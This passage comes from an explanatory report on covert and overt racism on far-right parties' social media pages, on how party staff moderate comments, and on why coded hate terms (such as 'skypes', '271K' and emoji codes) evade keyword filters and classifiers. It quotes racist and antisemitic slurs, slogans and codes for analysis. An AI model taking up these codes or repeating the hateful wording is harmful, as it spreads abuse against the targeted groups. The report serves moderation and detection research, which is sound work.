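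The appendix also gives some reason to doubt the party's restraint. It summarises one of the AfD's Facebook posts as "Savages (Afghans) Attacked a Kid in Munich". If "savages" was the party's own word and not the researchers' paraphrase, the post was overtly racist.

An earlier study shows how much covert racism the comments can contain. Schroeter (2022), in *Everything goes against the German here!*, found 68 posts about migration on the AfD's main Facebook page from October to December 2020, chose nine, and downloaded 14,635 comments and 5,062 replies. Schroeter set aside slurs and threats to study milder features that recurred under several posts. Commenters portrayed Germans as victims of migrants, who supposedly exploited, burdened and endangered them, and of a government that treated migrants better than its own people. They repeatedly contrasted the treatment of migrants with the situation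 of pensioners who collected bottles for the deposit.

Much of this was sarcastic. Commenters called migrants the government's "guests", a word that appeared 27 times per post on average, or "gold coins", normally an endearment for someone precious, which appeared about six times. One person suggested building mud huts so that refugees would feel at home. When the party posted that refugees had moved into a mansion, another said the grounds were large enough for public stonings. These comments express old stereotypes as mock hospitality, and neither "guests" nor "gold coins" would be useful on a keyword list.

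Some users said that they had been blocked or had comments removed before, or that they were holding back what they really wanted to write to avoid a ban. Moderation can therefore turn overt racism into covert racism without changing anyone's opinion. Some racism remained overt, and Schroeter also found comments that advocated violence against refugees. Because Schroeter selected both the posts and the features to look for, the study can't establish whether overt or covert racism was more common. The more than 14,000 comments contained only about 240 uses of "guests", some of which were probably sincere.

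### One Nation and Reform UK

Pauline Hanson's One Nation, Australia's most successful far-right party, was more openly hostile than the Spanish parties were thought to be. It published 581 posts on its main Facebook page from 25 January 2020 to 25 January 2021, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and 133 of them referred to both the virus and China. In these posts, the party warned of a "sneaky Chinese trick" on shoppers, "Chinese vultures" circling an airline and "Chinese gang shoppers" who had to be stamped out.

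Some posts criticize the Chinese government, such as those demanding that China answer for the pandemic or suggesting that the virus escaped from a laboratory. Others target people, as in "Chinese gang shoppers", which identifies people in Australia by ethnicity. The repeated images of Chinese people and companies as sneaky or predatory also draw on old stereotypes. Hanson rejected the charge of racism in a May 2020 post, writing that some people had demanded she retract the statement "I don't trust China" and that she would not. Racist comments were common under the posts, and Hanson often replied to them, but the figures don't include comments. They also exclude posts about Muslims or Indigenous Australians, whom the party has targeted at other times.

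In *Racism in Reform UK's Facebook communication*, Chatterjee and Nordstrom examined the right-wing populist party's page in the weeks before Britain's 2024 general election. They analysed posts, comments and interaction figures together to understand how a page attaches emotions such as fear and pity to particular groups. This material is well suited to testing the Spanish pattern, but their conference abstract reports no findings.

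Most of the other evidence about Reform UK comes from journalists, who looked at Facebook groups rather than the party's page. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2024) found frequent anti-Muslim comments in a dozen groups that supported the party, such as a claim that Britain was "over-run with Muslims". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) linked such groups more closely to the party. Georgie Laming of the campaign group Hope Not Hate told the Bureau that candidates and activists had recruited through a network of groups containing extreme racism. Reform UK withdrew support from several candidates over old social media posts, and its leader, Nigel Farage, partly blamed the snap election for poor vetting.

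These reports are good evidence about the people and groups they name, but the reporters were looking for extreme material and did not take a representative sample. In a group, members also write the posts themselves, so their racism cannot be read as a response to something the party implied.

### Studies that include other parties

A researcher who studies only a far-right party cannot tell whether its page is unusual. The Spanish study included one mainstream party for comparison, but the German and Australian studies included none. Italian and Danish researchers have covered parties across the political spectrum, including governing ones.

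Amnesty International Italia reports in *Barometro dell'odio* (2019) that 600 of its activists followed 1,419 election candidates on Facebook and Twitter for 23 days in February and March 2018. The candidates came from the four main parties and coalitions, including the centre-left, which was then in government. The activists recorded 787 offensive, racist or discriminatory statements by 129 candidates, 9 percent of those followed. Migrants were the subject of 91 percent of the statements. While the monitoring was still under way, Amnesty attributed half of the statements to the anti-immigration League, 27 percent to Brothers of Italy and 18 percent to Forza Italia (ANSA, 2018). The League's leader, Matteo Salvini, responded that he wanted to meet Amnesty.

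The difference between right and left is too large to dismiss, but the activists may have missed much of the covert material. Amnesty concedes that its definition of hate speech relied on a limited number of telltale words, and that activists could interpret its severity scale differently. A party that avoided those words would have appeared less hateful than it was. Each party's share also depends on how many candidates it had and how often they posted.

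Amnesty added users' comments to its study of the 2019 European election. It collected more than 4 million items from candidates' feeds, and about 180 activists rated 100,000 of them to see whether politicians' tone correlated with their audience's. Amnesty's director in Italy, Gianni Rufini, wrote that the results showed beyond reasonable doubt that very many candidates legitimise and stimulate hatred. A correlation between posts and comments can't prove that, because candidates who write hostile posts probably attract hostile followers.

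A smaller Italian study closely matches the Spanish pattern. According to L'Unione Sarda's *Cagliari, a graduate thesis denounces online hate*, a student compared posts by the politician Roberto Vannacci with the comments below them and found subtle hostility in the posts and direct insults in the comments. The thesis covers only a few posts, so it illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how often it occurs.

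For *Angreb & had i den offentlige debat på Facebook*, Ørtoft, Neesgaard and colleagues (2025) collected nearly everything on the Facebook pages of 192 Danish members of parliament and parties from March 2021 to June 2024, including 90,000 posts and 9.7 million comments. A classifier trained on Danish to find verbal attacks labeled 6.2 percent of the debate on politicians' pages as attacks, compared with 4.2 percent on news media pages. Attacks in the comments were 7.6 times as likely when the politician's post itself contained an attack.

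This is the strongest evidence that the tone of a post correlates with the tone of its comments. It is weaker evidence that one causes the other, because the same doubt about followers applies and some subjects provoke both posters and commenters.

The Danish figures also cover attacks of all kinds, not only racist ones. Just under half of the attacks across all the pages and groups in the study were hateful, meaning that they targeted people for a characteristic such as ethnicity, gender or disability. Of those, 35 percent concerned ethnicity or nationality, or roughly one in six of all attacks. A covertly racist post would often not count as an attack. The result therefore suggests that open hostility in a post goes with open hostility in the comments, whereas the Spanish claim is that hints in a post trigger open hostility. Schroeter cites research on a Swedish anti-immigration Facebook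 group that comes closer to the Spanish claim. In that group, how the first post framed a subject influenced whether violent and dehumanising language appeared in the discussion.

Ørtoft and colleagues also found a possible incentive for politicians to tolerate abuse. Posts with more attacks in the comments than average received 3.6 times as many interactions as the average politician's post. Part of this difference may be because popular posts attract more comments of every kind, including attacks.

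Racist comments can also come from a politician's opponents. Wesser, Chan and colleagues, in *Racism in politics and the media*, found that tweets directed at members of the German parliament contained racist statements more often when the member had a migration background. Those politicians presumably hadn't prompted the abuse with racist hints of their own. A high rate of racist comments on a page therefore doesn't show what the page's owner believes, unless someone has checked whom the comments attack.

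*Online Toxicity Around the 2025 German Federal Elections* covers more than 76,000 posts, mostly on X, that mentioned Germany's four largest parties in late February 2025. The average toxicity score was 0.16 for posts about the AfD and 0.15 for posts about each of the others. Because the posts came from anyone who discussed the parties, the near-identical scores don't rule out large differences between the parties' own pages.

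Several of the organisations in this field exist to oppose hate speech or defend democracy, which affects what they choose to study. INACH began with a party it already regarded as using hateful rhetoric and picked posts about migration. That is a sensible way to document a problem, but it doesn't give a good estimate of the problem's size. The organisations' aims don't make their examples false, and anyone can check the AfD's public posts.

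### How party staff moderate comments

The owner of a Facebook page can delete a comment, block its writer, or hide the comment so that only the writer and the writer's network can see it. Facebook does not tell writers that their comments have been hidden. Kalsnes and Ihlebæk (2020), in *Hiding hate speech*, tested these functions and interviewed communication advisers from eight parties in the Norwegian parliament. The advisers could not switch off comments on a page, so they had to choose between deleting and hiding them. They tended to hide comments to keep conflicts from escalating, because people who don't know they have been moderated don't complain about it.

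The advisers said they tolerated many hateful comments and rarely blocked anyone, because they wanted people to take part. Ertzeid reports that most of the parties had moderation guidelines, but that these were hard to find and never mentioned hiding comments. Kalsnes and Ihlebæk object that users who think they are still part of a discussion cannot learn what they did wrong. The objection is fair, although a user who learns the rules may find a politer way to write the same thing, as some of the AfD's commenters did.

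Many advisers also used Facebook's word filter, which hides any comment containing a listed word. The examples they gave were "quisling" (a traitor), "Nazi", "racist" and "Satan", which people mostly use to insult politicians. A filter with this list would hide a comment that called the party racist but not a sarcastic one about "guests". The parties may have listed racist slurs as well, but these examples suggest that staff used the filter at least partly to protect the party, not only minorities.

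Researchers cannot download hidden comments. Facebook's counters showed about 23,500 comments on the nine posts Schroeter studied, some 8,800 more than the tool retrieved. Schroeter suggests that moderators may have hidden some of the missing comments. The gap shrinks to about 16 percent if the counters include replies. On one post, however, the retrieved comments and replies together exceed Facebook's total, so the counters are not a reliable measure of moderation.

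Ørtoft and colleagues think moderation removes very little. They cite an earlier study of the Facebook pages of Swedish politicians and news media, in which only 0.5 percent of comments disappeared, and 8 percent of the comments that disappeared were illegal, hateful or derogatory. Parties elsewhere may moderate more strictly. A word filter also acts immediately, so researchers who compare successive downloads of a page may never see the comments the filter catches.

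### What researchers can still collect

The Spanish researchers could download whole pages with Netvizz, which stopped working in 2019. Many others followed public pages with CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Facebook's parent company, Meta. Meta closed it in August 2024 and replaced it with the Meta Content Library, which lets approved researchers search and read public posts. They can download posts only from pages with more than 15,000 likes or followers, and from personal profiles with a verified badge or at least 25,000 followers.

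Because of these limits, Democracy Reporting International's study of the AfD could download only 13,597 of the 53,000 posts its researchers could read, about a quarter, from 155 of the 957 accounts. Only 12 of the 513 municipal pages qualified. The organisation notes that many of the excluded pages have large audiences for the small places they serve, and that researchers can now check them only by hand. The percentages for campaign subjects therefore describe the party's best-known accounts.

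The same rule would have prevented most of the Spanish study. All seven far-right pages had well under 15,000 likes, so researchers relying only on the Meta Content Library could not have downloaded any of their posts. The rule makes small parties, which are often the most extreme, the hardest to study.

The Danish researchers avoided the problem on politicians' pages by collecting data every day through Facebook's Graph API, an interface for other programs. They estimate that they obtained more than 99 percent of the posts and comments, apart from those removed before each collection. For public groups, they had to use a program that copies web pages, and their sample covered an estimated 0.28 percent of the debate. Because of such differences in access, comparing figures from different countries is risky.

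Data from X has also become harder to get. The *Mappa dell'Intolleranza* (2026), an annual survey of online hate in Italy by Vox – Osservatorio Italiano sui Diritti, relied on a commercial partner for its data. Vox says X's increasingly restrictive policies would otherwise have prevented the research. In Norway, researchers studied anti-Muslim hate speech using about a million public comments written on Facebook and Twitter between 2010 and 2022. OsloMet's *How Machine Learning Uncovers Hidden Trends in Online Hate* reports that changes in the companies' policies have since made similar projects more expensive and difficult.

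Researchers with complete access to official pages would still miss much of what people see about a party, and a party can keep its own page fairly clean when supporters make videos for it. The University of Copenhagen's *AfD dominated TikTok in the German election* reports that the AfD's hashtag was the most used of any party's on TikTok every day during the 2025 German campaign, and that most of this visibility came from ordinary users, both supporters and critics.

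## How coded terms get past keyword filters

The word filter that Norwegian party staff used on Facebook is the simplest kind of automated detection. It misses hateful posts that contain no listed words and flags harmless posts that happen to contain one. Adding a coded term to the list works well if hardly anyone uses the term innocently. But most documented codes are ordinary words, numbers or emoji, and a filter that listed them would mainly flag posts by people who have never heard of the code.

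### What a keyword filter does

A keyword filter works in three steps:

1. It normalises the text, which means putting it into a standard form. It typically changes capitals to small letters and strips punctuation, and it may reduce words to their dictionary form, so that "skypes" becomes "skype".
2. It looks for each item on its list in the normalised text.
3. If it finds one, it hides or blocks the post, or flags it for a moderator.

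Each of the four pairs of posts below has a hateful post and a harmless one that share a word or symbol. The filter's list contains one slur. Two of the hateful posts use documented codes. In 2016 some Twitter users wrote "skypes" to mean Jews, and antisemitic posts use "juice" and the juice-box emoji in the same way, according to *Coded Hate*, a list of codes from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism.

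| Post | Hateful? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| A user insults a neighbour with the listed slur | Yes | Yes |
| A victim quotes the slur that a stranger shouted | No | Yes |
| "The skypes will pay for their lies" | Yes | No |
| "I skype my mum every day" | No | No |
| A juice-box emoji followed by "propaganda" | Yes | No |
| A juice-box emoji followed by "and a sandwich for lunch" | No | No |
| "People from that country are too lazy to work" | Yes | No |
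| "I was too lazy to work today" | No | No |

The filter flags two posts and one of them is hateful, so its precision is 1/2. It finds one of the four hateful posts, so its recall is 1/4, and its F1 score is 1/3.

Suppose the filter's owner adds "skype" and the juice-box emoji to the list. The filter now flags six posts, three of them hateful, so recall rises to 3/4 and precision stays at 1/2. Precision would be lower in real conversations, which have far more innocent uses of these terms for every hateful one than the single use in this example. The post about lazy people would still get through, because nobody could sensibly ban "lazy" or "work".

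More sophisticated tools can behave much like keyword filters. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, which Twitch describes as a machine-learning tool for moderating chat on its streaming site. Streamers can also add their own list of blocked words. The researchers sent more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets to private test channels. AutoMod caught 22 percent of the hateful comments, and 56 percent of the comments it blocked were hateful. On two datasets of implicit hate speech, one of them built by ElSherief and colleagues, it caught only 6 and 7 percent.

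To test whether AutoMod depended on slurs, the researchers took 110 offensive comments that it had missed and replaced the name of the group in each with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. The researchers also had an LLM use 20 sensitive phrases in harmless sentences, some educational and some empowering. Twitch's rules allow such uses, but AutoMod blocked 89.5 percent of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5 percent at the strictest.

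The 89.5 percent comes from harmless sentences designed to contain sensitive phrases, so it does not mean that AutoMod blocks most harmless chat. Across the four datasets, AutoMod let through 84 percent of the harmless comments. One of the datasets rates comments for offensiveness, not hate, so AutoMod may have been right under Twitch's rules to allow some of the "missed" comments. Neither point explains why swapping in a slur changed the result every time.

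### The main kinds of coding

Altered spellings are the easiest coded terms to deal with. J-Wire's *Hate in plain sight* reports that CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism online, found 64 TikTok accounts that used a call to kill Jews with the first letters of the two words swapped. A filter that lists only the original phrase misses the altered one because the characters differ. But hardly anyone would write the altered phrase by accident, so once moderators know about it, they can add it to the filter with few false alarms. TikTok removed most of the accounts after CyberWell alerted it.

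Substitute words are harder to filter because they also have ordinary meanings. A keyword filter can find "skype" or "juice", but it cannot distinguish the coded use from the ordinary one. Phrases whose initials carry the message pose the same problem. ADL documents "Totally Joyful Day", whose initials stand for a slogan calling for the death of Jews, and "Happy Hedgehog", whose initials stand for "Heil Hitler".

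A number or emoji can make a post hateful even when all its words are ordinary. Holocaust deniers use "271K" to refer to the false claim that only about 271,000 Jews were killed, but 271 can also be a price or a house number. The fire-extinguisher emoji became an antisemitic symbol after the Polish politician Grzegorz Braun used an extinguisher to put out Hanukkah candles in parliament in late 2023. A filter that strips symbols from a post before checking it for banned terms would miss the emoji.

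Some dog whistles are ordinary political phrases. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) quotes a post on Gab, a social network popular with the far right, that promoted a petition to bar "dual citizens" from government. Many readers would take this as a proposal about nationality law, but others would recognise the old accusation that Jews are loyal to another country. People also argue about dual citizenship for reasons unrelated to Jews, so even a human moderator may need to know who wrote the post and where.

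A metaphor can convey hatred through its comparison even when every word in it is innocent. Holocaust deniers use cookies to stand for Jews when they ask whether anyone could bake "6 million cookies" in five years with the ovens available. The ADL traces this code to at least 2017. A keyword filter would miss the question because it contains only baking terms, and a filter that listed "cookies" or "ovens" would flag recipes.

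Word lists also miss irony, because ironic words are often positive. The AfD's "cultural enrichers" and its commenters' "guests" are compliments or courtesies when meant sincerely. A list of stereotypes would not help much either, because people can phrase the same stereotype in many ways. The tweet telling an Indigenous organisation in Ecuador to educate its people out of their ignorance contains no coded terms.

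These last two kinds are common. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that stereotypes account for 17.9 percent of the implicit hate labels in ElSherief and colleagues' full dataset, and irony for 12.6 percent. These figures suggest that even a perfect list of codes would miss much of the implicit hate, though they do not measure how many tweets it would miss, because some of them may also contain a coded term.

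### Two attempts to classify codes

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Code*, sort implicit hate speech into six "codetypes", which are ways of disguising a hateful meaning:

- irony, where the intended meaning conflicts with the literal one
- metaphor, such as comparing a group to animals
- pun, which includes replacing a word with one that sounds similar
- argot, the vocabulary of a particular community
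- abbreviation, such as "WPWW" for "White Pride World Wide"
- idiom, meaning informal or regional expressions

The researchers began with lists of Chinese rhetorical devices and ways of forming new internet words. They removed near-duplicates and candidates that had no entry in Chinese or English Wikipedia, which left ten. Three annotators then sorted 200 Chinese posts into these ten categories or "none", and the researchers kept the six most frequent, which covered about 80 percent of the posts. The annotators' agreement was only moderate (0.43, where 1 is perfect), so the boundaries between the categories are uncertain. A selection based on 200 Chinese posts may also leave out devices that matter more in English.

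*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, June 2026) classifies coded language differently, by the steps a reader takes to recover the hidden meaning. Its taxonomy has 11 classes and 33 subclasses, and covers coded language on any subject, including drugs, sex and self-harm. The researchers deliberately ignored why people use a code. The table shows roughly how the two schemes correspond.

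| Kind of coding | Codetype (2025) | Class in the 2026 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | Pun, if based on sound | Orthographic transformation or phonetic substitution |
| Substitute word or dog whistle | Argot | Conventional sign reassignment |
| Initials | Abbreviation | Formal compression |
| Letters turned into numbers | None | Formal encoding systems |
| Emoji | None | Pictorial and symbolic encoding |
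| Metaphor | Metaphor | Metaphorical and metonymic encoding |
| Irony | Irony | None |
| Stereotype in ordinary words | None | None |

The 2026 taxonomy is better suited to finding disguised words, and the codetypes come closer to describing hateful rhetoric. Neither covers plainly worded stereotypes, which have no hidden meaning to decode, so a moderator who relied on either would still miss an important part of covert racism.

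Firoozfar and colleagues tested their taxonomy on 1,400 TikTok captions from March to May 2026 and 600 Bluesky posts. They included it in their instructions to three LLMs for finding coded language. Accuracy rose from 78.5 to 84.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and by one and three percentage points for the other two models. All three models found more of the coded expressions, but for GPT-5.4 and one of the others, a larger share of the expressions they marked were false alarms.

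However, coded posts are often harmless. One code in the sample was "161", which stands for Anti-Fascist Action because A and F are the first and sixth letters of the alphabet. Firoozfar and colleagues note that vulnerable people also use codes to discuss sensitive subjects, and they advise against automatically removing posts just because they contain codes. Wei and colleagues encountered a similar problem when a model they had given descriptions of the codetypes classified a harmless Chinese comment as hateful, apparently because it contained the local abbreviation for "LOL".

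### Google, Skype and Skittles in 2016

The best-documented substitution began as an attack on a filter. In 2016, after Google's Jigsaw unit presented software for detecting online abuse, users of the anonymous message board 4chan responded with "Operation Google". They used the company's name as an insult for Black people so that Google would have to filter out its own name. Kantrowitz, in *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship*, traced the idea to a 4chan discussion about the software.

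A full list of codes appeared on 4chan on 21 September, according to Mic's *4chan's new racist code*. "Yahoo" meant a Mexican, "Skype" a Jew and "Skittle" a Muslim. Two days earlier, Donald Trump Jr. had tweeted a picture of a bowl of Skittles, comparing them to Syrian refugees because a few would supposedly kill you. "Skype" was apparently chosen because it sounds like an antisemitic slur, according to CTech's *Skypes, Skittles, and Yahoos*. When Mic asked Twitter how users should flag such posts, a spokesperson sent links to the company's abuse policy and to a web page explaining the code.

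Journalists disagreed about the purpose of the code. Many described it as a secret way around censorship, but Couts argued in *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google* that its users at first wanted everyone to understand it. Each account may be true of different users. Even when people have read about the code and understand it, a filter still cannot block its words without causing trouble.

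Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, tried to separate the hateful uses from the innocent ones. They collected about a month of tweets, starting from 23 September 2016, containing any of six codes, which also included "Bing" for Chinese people and "butterfly" for gay people. This gave them about 250,000 different tweets in English. They read and labelled randomly selected tweets until they had similar numbers of hateful (1,048) and benign (951) ones. A tweet counted as hateful only if it used a code word to target a group, so a tweet warning a racist that "we know what googles yahoos skypes and skittles are" counted as benign.

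They then recorded only which common words each tweet contained and trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the best boundary between two classes. The classifier relied on the other words in each tweet. Hateful tweets more often contained "#altright", "gas" or triple parentheses, an older antisemitic symbol. No single clue was strong, but together they let the classifier label 79 percent of the tweets correctly. It found 873 of the 1,048 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 236 of the 951 others.

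This was a good result for such a simple method, since every tweet contained a code word and a keyword filter could not have distinguished between them. But the researchers trained and tested the classifier on tweets from a few weeks of an American election campaign. Several of its clues, such as "#MAGA", came from that campaign, so it might have done worse a year later. Many people also used "#MAGA" as a political slogan without any racist code.

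### Why listing the word flags mostly innocent posts

About half of the tweets that Magu and colleagues labelled were hateful because the researchers selected them that way. Among all posts that mention Skype, the hateful share would be far smaller. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 are hateful. A filter that listed "skype" would flag all 10,000. Its recall would be perfect, but its precision would be 1 percent, and it would wrongly flag 9,900 posts about video calls.

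The classifier would do only slightly better. At the error rates Magu and colleagues measured, it would find about 83 of the 100 hateful posts and wrongly flag about 2,460 innocent ones, so only about 3 percent of the flagged posts would be hateful. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the hateful posts. This example assumes that 1 percent of the posts are hateful, but the problem arises with any code whose innocent uses greatly outnumber the hateful ones.

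A moderator could require two terms together, such as "skypes" and "gas". This would spare nearly everyone discussing video calls and still catch one of the phrases that Magu and colleagues found most often. It would miss "The skypes will pay for their lies", which The Jewish Chronicle's *New far right code words emerge on social media* quoted. Magu and colleagues instead counted flagged tweets by account and used a threshold of four to identify potential aggressors. One misclassified tweet would not be enough to identify someone as a potential aggressor, but a person who constantly tweeted about Skype might still be misidentified.

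ADL warns that many uses of the phrases and symbols on its list are likely to be innocent, and that none should count as hateful without a clear extremist connection. The list can therefore help a moderator who already has a reason to look at an account, but a filter that blocked everything on it would probably remove many innocent posts.

### How codes spread and change

A code has to be easy enough for newcomers to learn, so outsiders can discover it too. In the summer of 2016, for example, far-right users put triple parentheses around names to mark people as Jewish, and a browser extension helped spread the practice. Because parentheses are not inherently offensive, Quartz's *Alt-right trolls are using these code words for racial slurs online* called them "nearly impossible to remove systematically". After news reports exposed the practice in June, thousands of people, Jewish and otherwise,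 put parentheses around their own names, so the symbol no longer reliably identified either Jews or antisemites.

In the tweets that Magu and colleagues collected, many people who wrote "skype" in the coded sense also used triple parentheses. Some people had evidently added the new code to the old one, although The Forward's *Online racists come up with new offensive codewords* reported that racists had moved on from the parentheses to "Skypes". The researchers also looked for other new terms among the frequent users they had identified and found none, which they took as a sign that people adopt codes slowly.

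Use of the 2016 codes rose sharply in early October and peaked around the 4th. Magu and colleagues linked the peak to the second presidential debate, but the debate was on 9 October. Their data show that coded abuse can increase quickly, but they don't show what caused this increase.

Some codes stay in use for years after they are exposed. The cookie metaphor was still on the ADL's list long after 2017. "Noticing", which refers to supposedly noticing that powerful people are Jewish, dates from around 2019 and trended on Twitter in 2022 after a campaign organised on 4chan. Other codes come from the news. In January 2025, Elon Musk twice extended an arm at an event for President Trump's inauguration and said "My heart goes out to you". Neo-Nazis then adopted the sentence as a coded signal of shared bigotry. People still use those words to express sympathy, so a filter that included them would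 flag condolences.

A code can also change its meaning while its form stays the same. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, followed a series of TikTok trends involving gnomes. In the earlier videos, kindly gnomes stood for a traditional, pre-modern Europe. In a later "gnome hunting" trend, they represented Jews, and users added the phrase "millions wear the hats". A list that recorded the earlier meaning would then have been out of date.

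More recent evidence from TikTok suggests that users openly teach one another the codes. For VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe read comments under the Daily Mail's video of Musk's gesture. The video had 70 million views and 131,000 comments by 26 January 2025. Some commenters used a taco emoji for Hispanic people and a gorilla or watermelon for Black people, and others explained to newcomers how to use the codes. The watermelon is also a widespread symbol of support for Palestinians, so the emoji alone would be a poor basis for removing a comment.

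The researchers selected the comments by hand from a single, exceptionally controversial video, so their study does not show how common such codes are on TikTok. It does show that the codes depend less on secrecy than one might expect. Users who explain a code in public reveal it to anyone who reads the comments, but they can still deny the hateful meaning when challenged, and a word filter still detects only a reference to tacos.

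TikTok's hashtags help coded material reach people who were not looking for it. Risius and David studied a far-right community on TikTok whose videos refer to Agartha, a mythical underground kingdom. About 87 percent of the community's connections to other parts of TikTok came from ordinary hashtags, such as the one for the children's game Roblox. Some of the videos flash far-right symbols for a fraction of a second, and a filter that checks captions would miss them if the caption only named a game.

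### Searching for new codes

Keeping a list up to date by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate the search for new codes. Most methods start from known codes, called seeds, and look for other expressions that people use in similar ways. Word2Vec, for example, represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. If people write about "skypes" the way others write about Jews, the two words should end up with similar numbers.

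In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) relied more on human readers. They studied Chinese reviews on Google Maps in which customers hid complaints from business owners, but their procedure could also be used for hate speech. They took 100 coded expressions from known examples, searched for other reviews containing them, read the results, and added any new codes to the dictionary. They repeated this until they found nothing new, and also checked reviews whose machine translations looked odd. They collected 900 coded reviews and 184 different expressions.

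This method works best when new codes appear alongside old ones, and it could miss a community that shares no vocabulary with the starting list. It also takes a lot of reading. Wan and colleagues checked 5,391 restaurant reviews one by one and found codes in only 19 (0.35 percent).

Sasse and colleagues created FETCH!, a benchmark that measures how well a program can discover dog whistles. The program receives a large collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles that occur in it, and must propose others. The researchers then check its proposals against the remaining four-fifths. For two of the three collections, the known dog whistles come from a published list of about 340. The collections differ in how difficult they are:

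- about 16,000 Reddit posts, each containing a dog whistle that an LLM had identified
- about 300,000 posts from Gab, where coded hate is more common than on most networks
- 7 million tweets from 2017 to 2022, of which 1 million contained a term from the list

Precision here is the share of proposed terms that are on the list, and recall is the share of the hidden terms that the program found. To combine them, the researchers used F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight because a person would have to check the proposals:

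F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

The older methods did badly. Word2Vec scored 0.06 on Reddit and about 0.02 on the other two collections, and programs that predict which word or phrase could fill a gap in a sentence did even worse. Sasse and colleagues therefore built their own system, EarShot. It first converts every post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each post that contains a seed, it then finds the post with the most similar meaning, even if the two share no words.

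EarShot has two ways of extracting terms from these similar posts. In DIRECT, an LLM lists all the dog whistles it can find in them. In PREDICT, a hate speech classifier or an LLM first discards posts that seem harmless, and a separate program then picks out the most important words from the rest. The table gives the best result for each version by F0.5.

| Posts | Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
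|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Word2Vec | 5.5% | 8.4% | 0.06 |
| Reddit | EarShot PREDICT | 14.9% | 13.5% | 0.15 |
| Reddit | EarShot DIRECT | 20.3% | 56.3% | 0.23 |
| Gab | Word2Vec | 1.6% | 4.1% | 0.02 |
| Gab | EarShot PREDICT | 14.8% | 1.7% | 0.06 |
| Gab | EarShot DIRECT | 3.0% | 13.6% | 0.04 |
| Twitter | Word2Vec | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.02 |
| Twitter | EarShot PREDICT | 10.0% | 1.5% | 0.05 |
| Twitter | EarShot DIRECT | 0.9% | 60.3% | 0.01 |

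EarShot is clearly better than the older methods, but on Twitter it was still far from practical. DIRECT found most of the hidden terms, but more than 99 of every 100 proposals were wrong, so a moderator would have had to check thousands. PREDICT's list was much shorter and one proposal in ten was right, but it included only about two of the roughly 140 hidden terms. Sasse and colleagues concluded in a 2024 preprint of the paper that this performance was not good enough for real-world use.

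No method found the emoji codes, such as the "OK" hand sign and the glass of milk that white supremacists use. The methods also missed phrases with many ordinary uses, including "Federal Reserve" and "New York elite", and several recent terms, such as "jogger". Racists began to use "jogger" for Black people in 2020 after the shooting of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who was out running. EarShot usually returned older, better-known terms, although it found a few newer ones on Reddit.

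On Gab, the best version of EarShot mostly found explicit slurs, while the much simpler Word2Vec found subtler terms such as "africanization". The researchers attribute this partly to the classifier that PREDICT uses to discard harmless posts. If the classifier recognises only overt hatred, it discards covertly hateful posts before the search for coded terms.

The scoring may also understate how well EarShot works. A proposal counts as wrong if it is not on the list, so a genuine dog whistle that nobody had recorded would lower the score. On Gab and Twitter, the researchers also found dog whistles by matching text, without checking whether the writer meant them as codes, so the collections include innocent uses of the same phrases and are less useful as clues.

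The LLMs in EarShot were small, freely available models from 2023 and 2024, so current models could probably score higher. Someone would still have to check a better model's proposals, and a confirmed dog whistle would often be another ordinary phrase that a keyword filter could not safely block.

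## How trained classifiers handle covert racism

A trained classifier doesn't depend on a list of forbidden words, so it can in principle recognise a sanitised stereotype as well as a slur. The best evidence that this works comes from Ecuador, where a model adapted to local language scored almost as well on covert as on overt racism. However, classifiers usually do worse on posts that differ from their training data. Covert racism is also a small share of most conversations, so even a fairly accurate classifier can flag more innocent posts than racist ones.

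### How a classifier learns from labelled posts

A classifier turns each labelled post into numbers, predicts the label, and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. After many rounds, researchers test it on labelled posts it was not trained on. Classifiers differ mainly in how they turn text into numbers.

The simplest ones count words. Logistic regression gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a post, and converts the total into a probability:

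probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here x₁ is the number of times the first word occurs, w₁ is its weight, and b is a constant. A slur gets a large positive weight, and most words get a weight near zero. The support vector machine (SVM) that Magu and colleagues trained on the 2016 codes also worked from the words in each tweet. Such models count words but ignore their order, so they give the same score to "Migrants are not lazy, locals are" and "Locals are not lazy, migrants are."

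Other classifiers use the lists of numbers, or vectors, that programs such as Word2Vec assign to words. Because "lazy" and "idle" have similar vectors, a classifier trained on racist posts containing one may also respond to the other. But each word has only one fixed vector. Dávila Gordillo and colleagues give the example of "bear", which has the same vector in "grizzly bear", "teddy bear", "bear fruit" and "bear a loss". A neural network that processes the vectors in order can partly distinguish these meanings, but the vector it starts with for each word blends them all.

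Contextual models, such as BERT and XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R), compute a new vector each time a word occurs. They repeatedly update this vector using all the other words in the post, so "bear" has a different vector in "grizzly bear" than in "bear fruit". This could help a model distinguish a tweet that calls a minister ignorant of economics from one that calls a whole people ignorant. Developers first train these models to predict hidden words in a huge amount of ordinary text. Researchers then train them on labelled posts, a step known as fine-tuning.

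### Building a classifier for Ecuador

Dávila Gordillo and colleagues studied tweets about Ecuador's Indigenous people, particularly during the Indigenous strike of October 2019. They drew a third of their training tweets at random. Another third contained the Spanish words for "Indigenous" or "Indian", and the rest contained other expressions associated with Indigenous people. This gave them more racist examples than a random sample would have.

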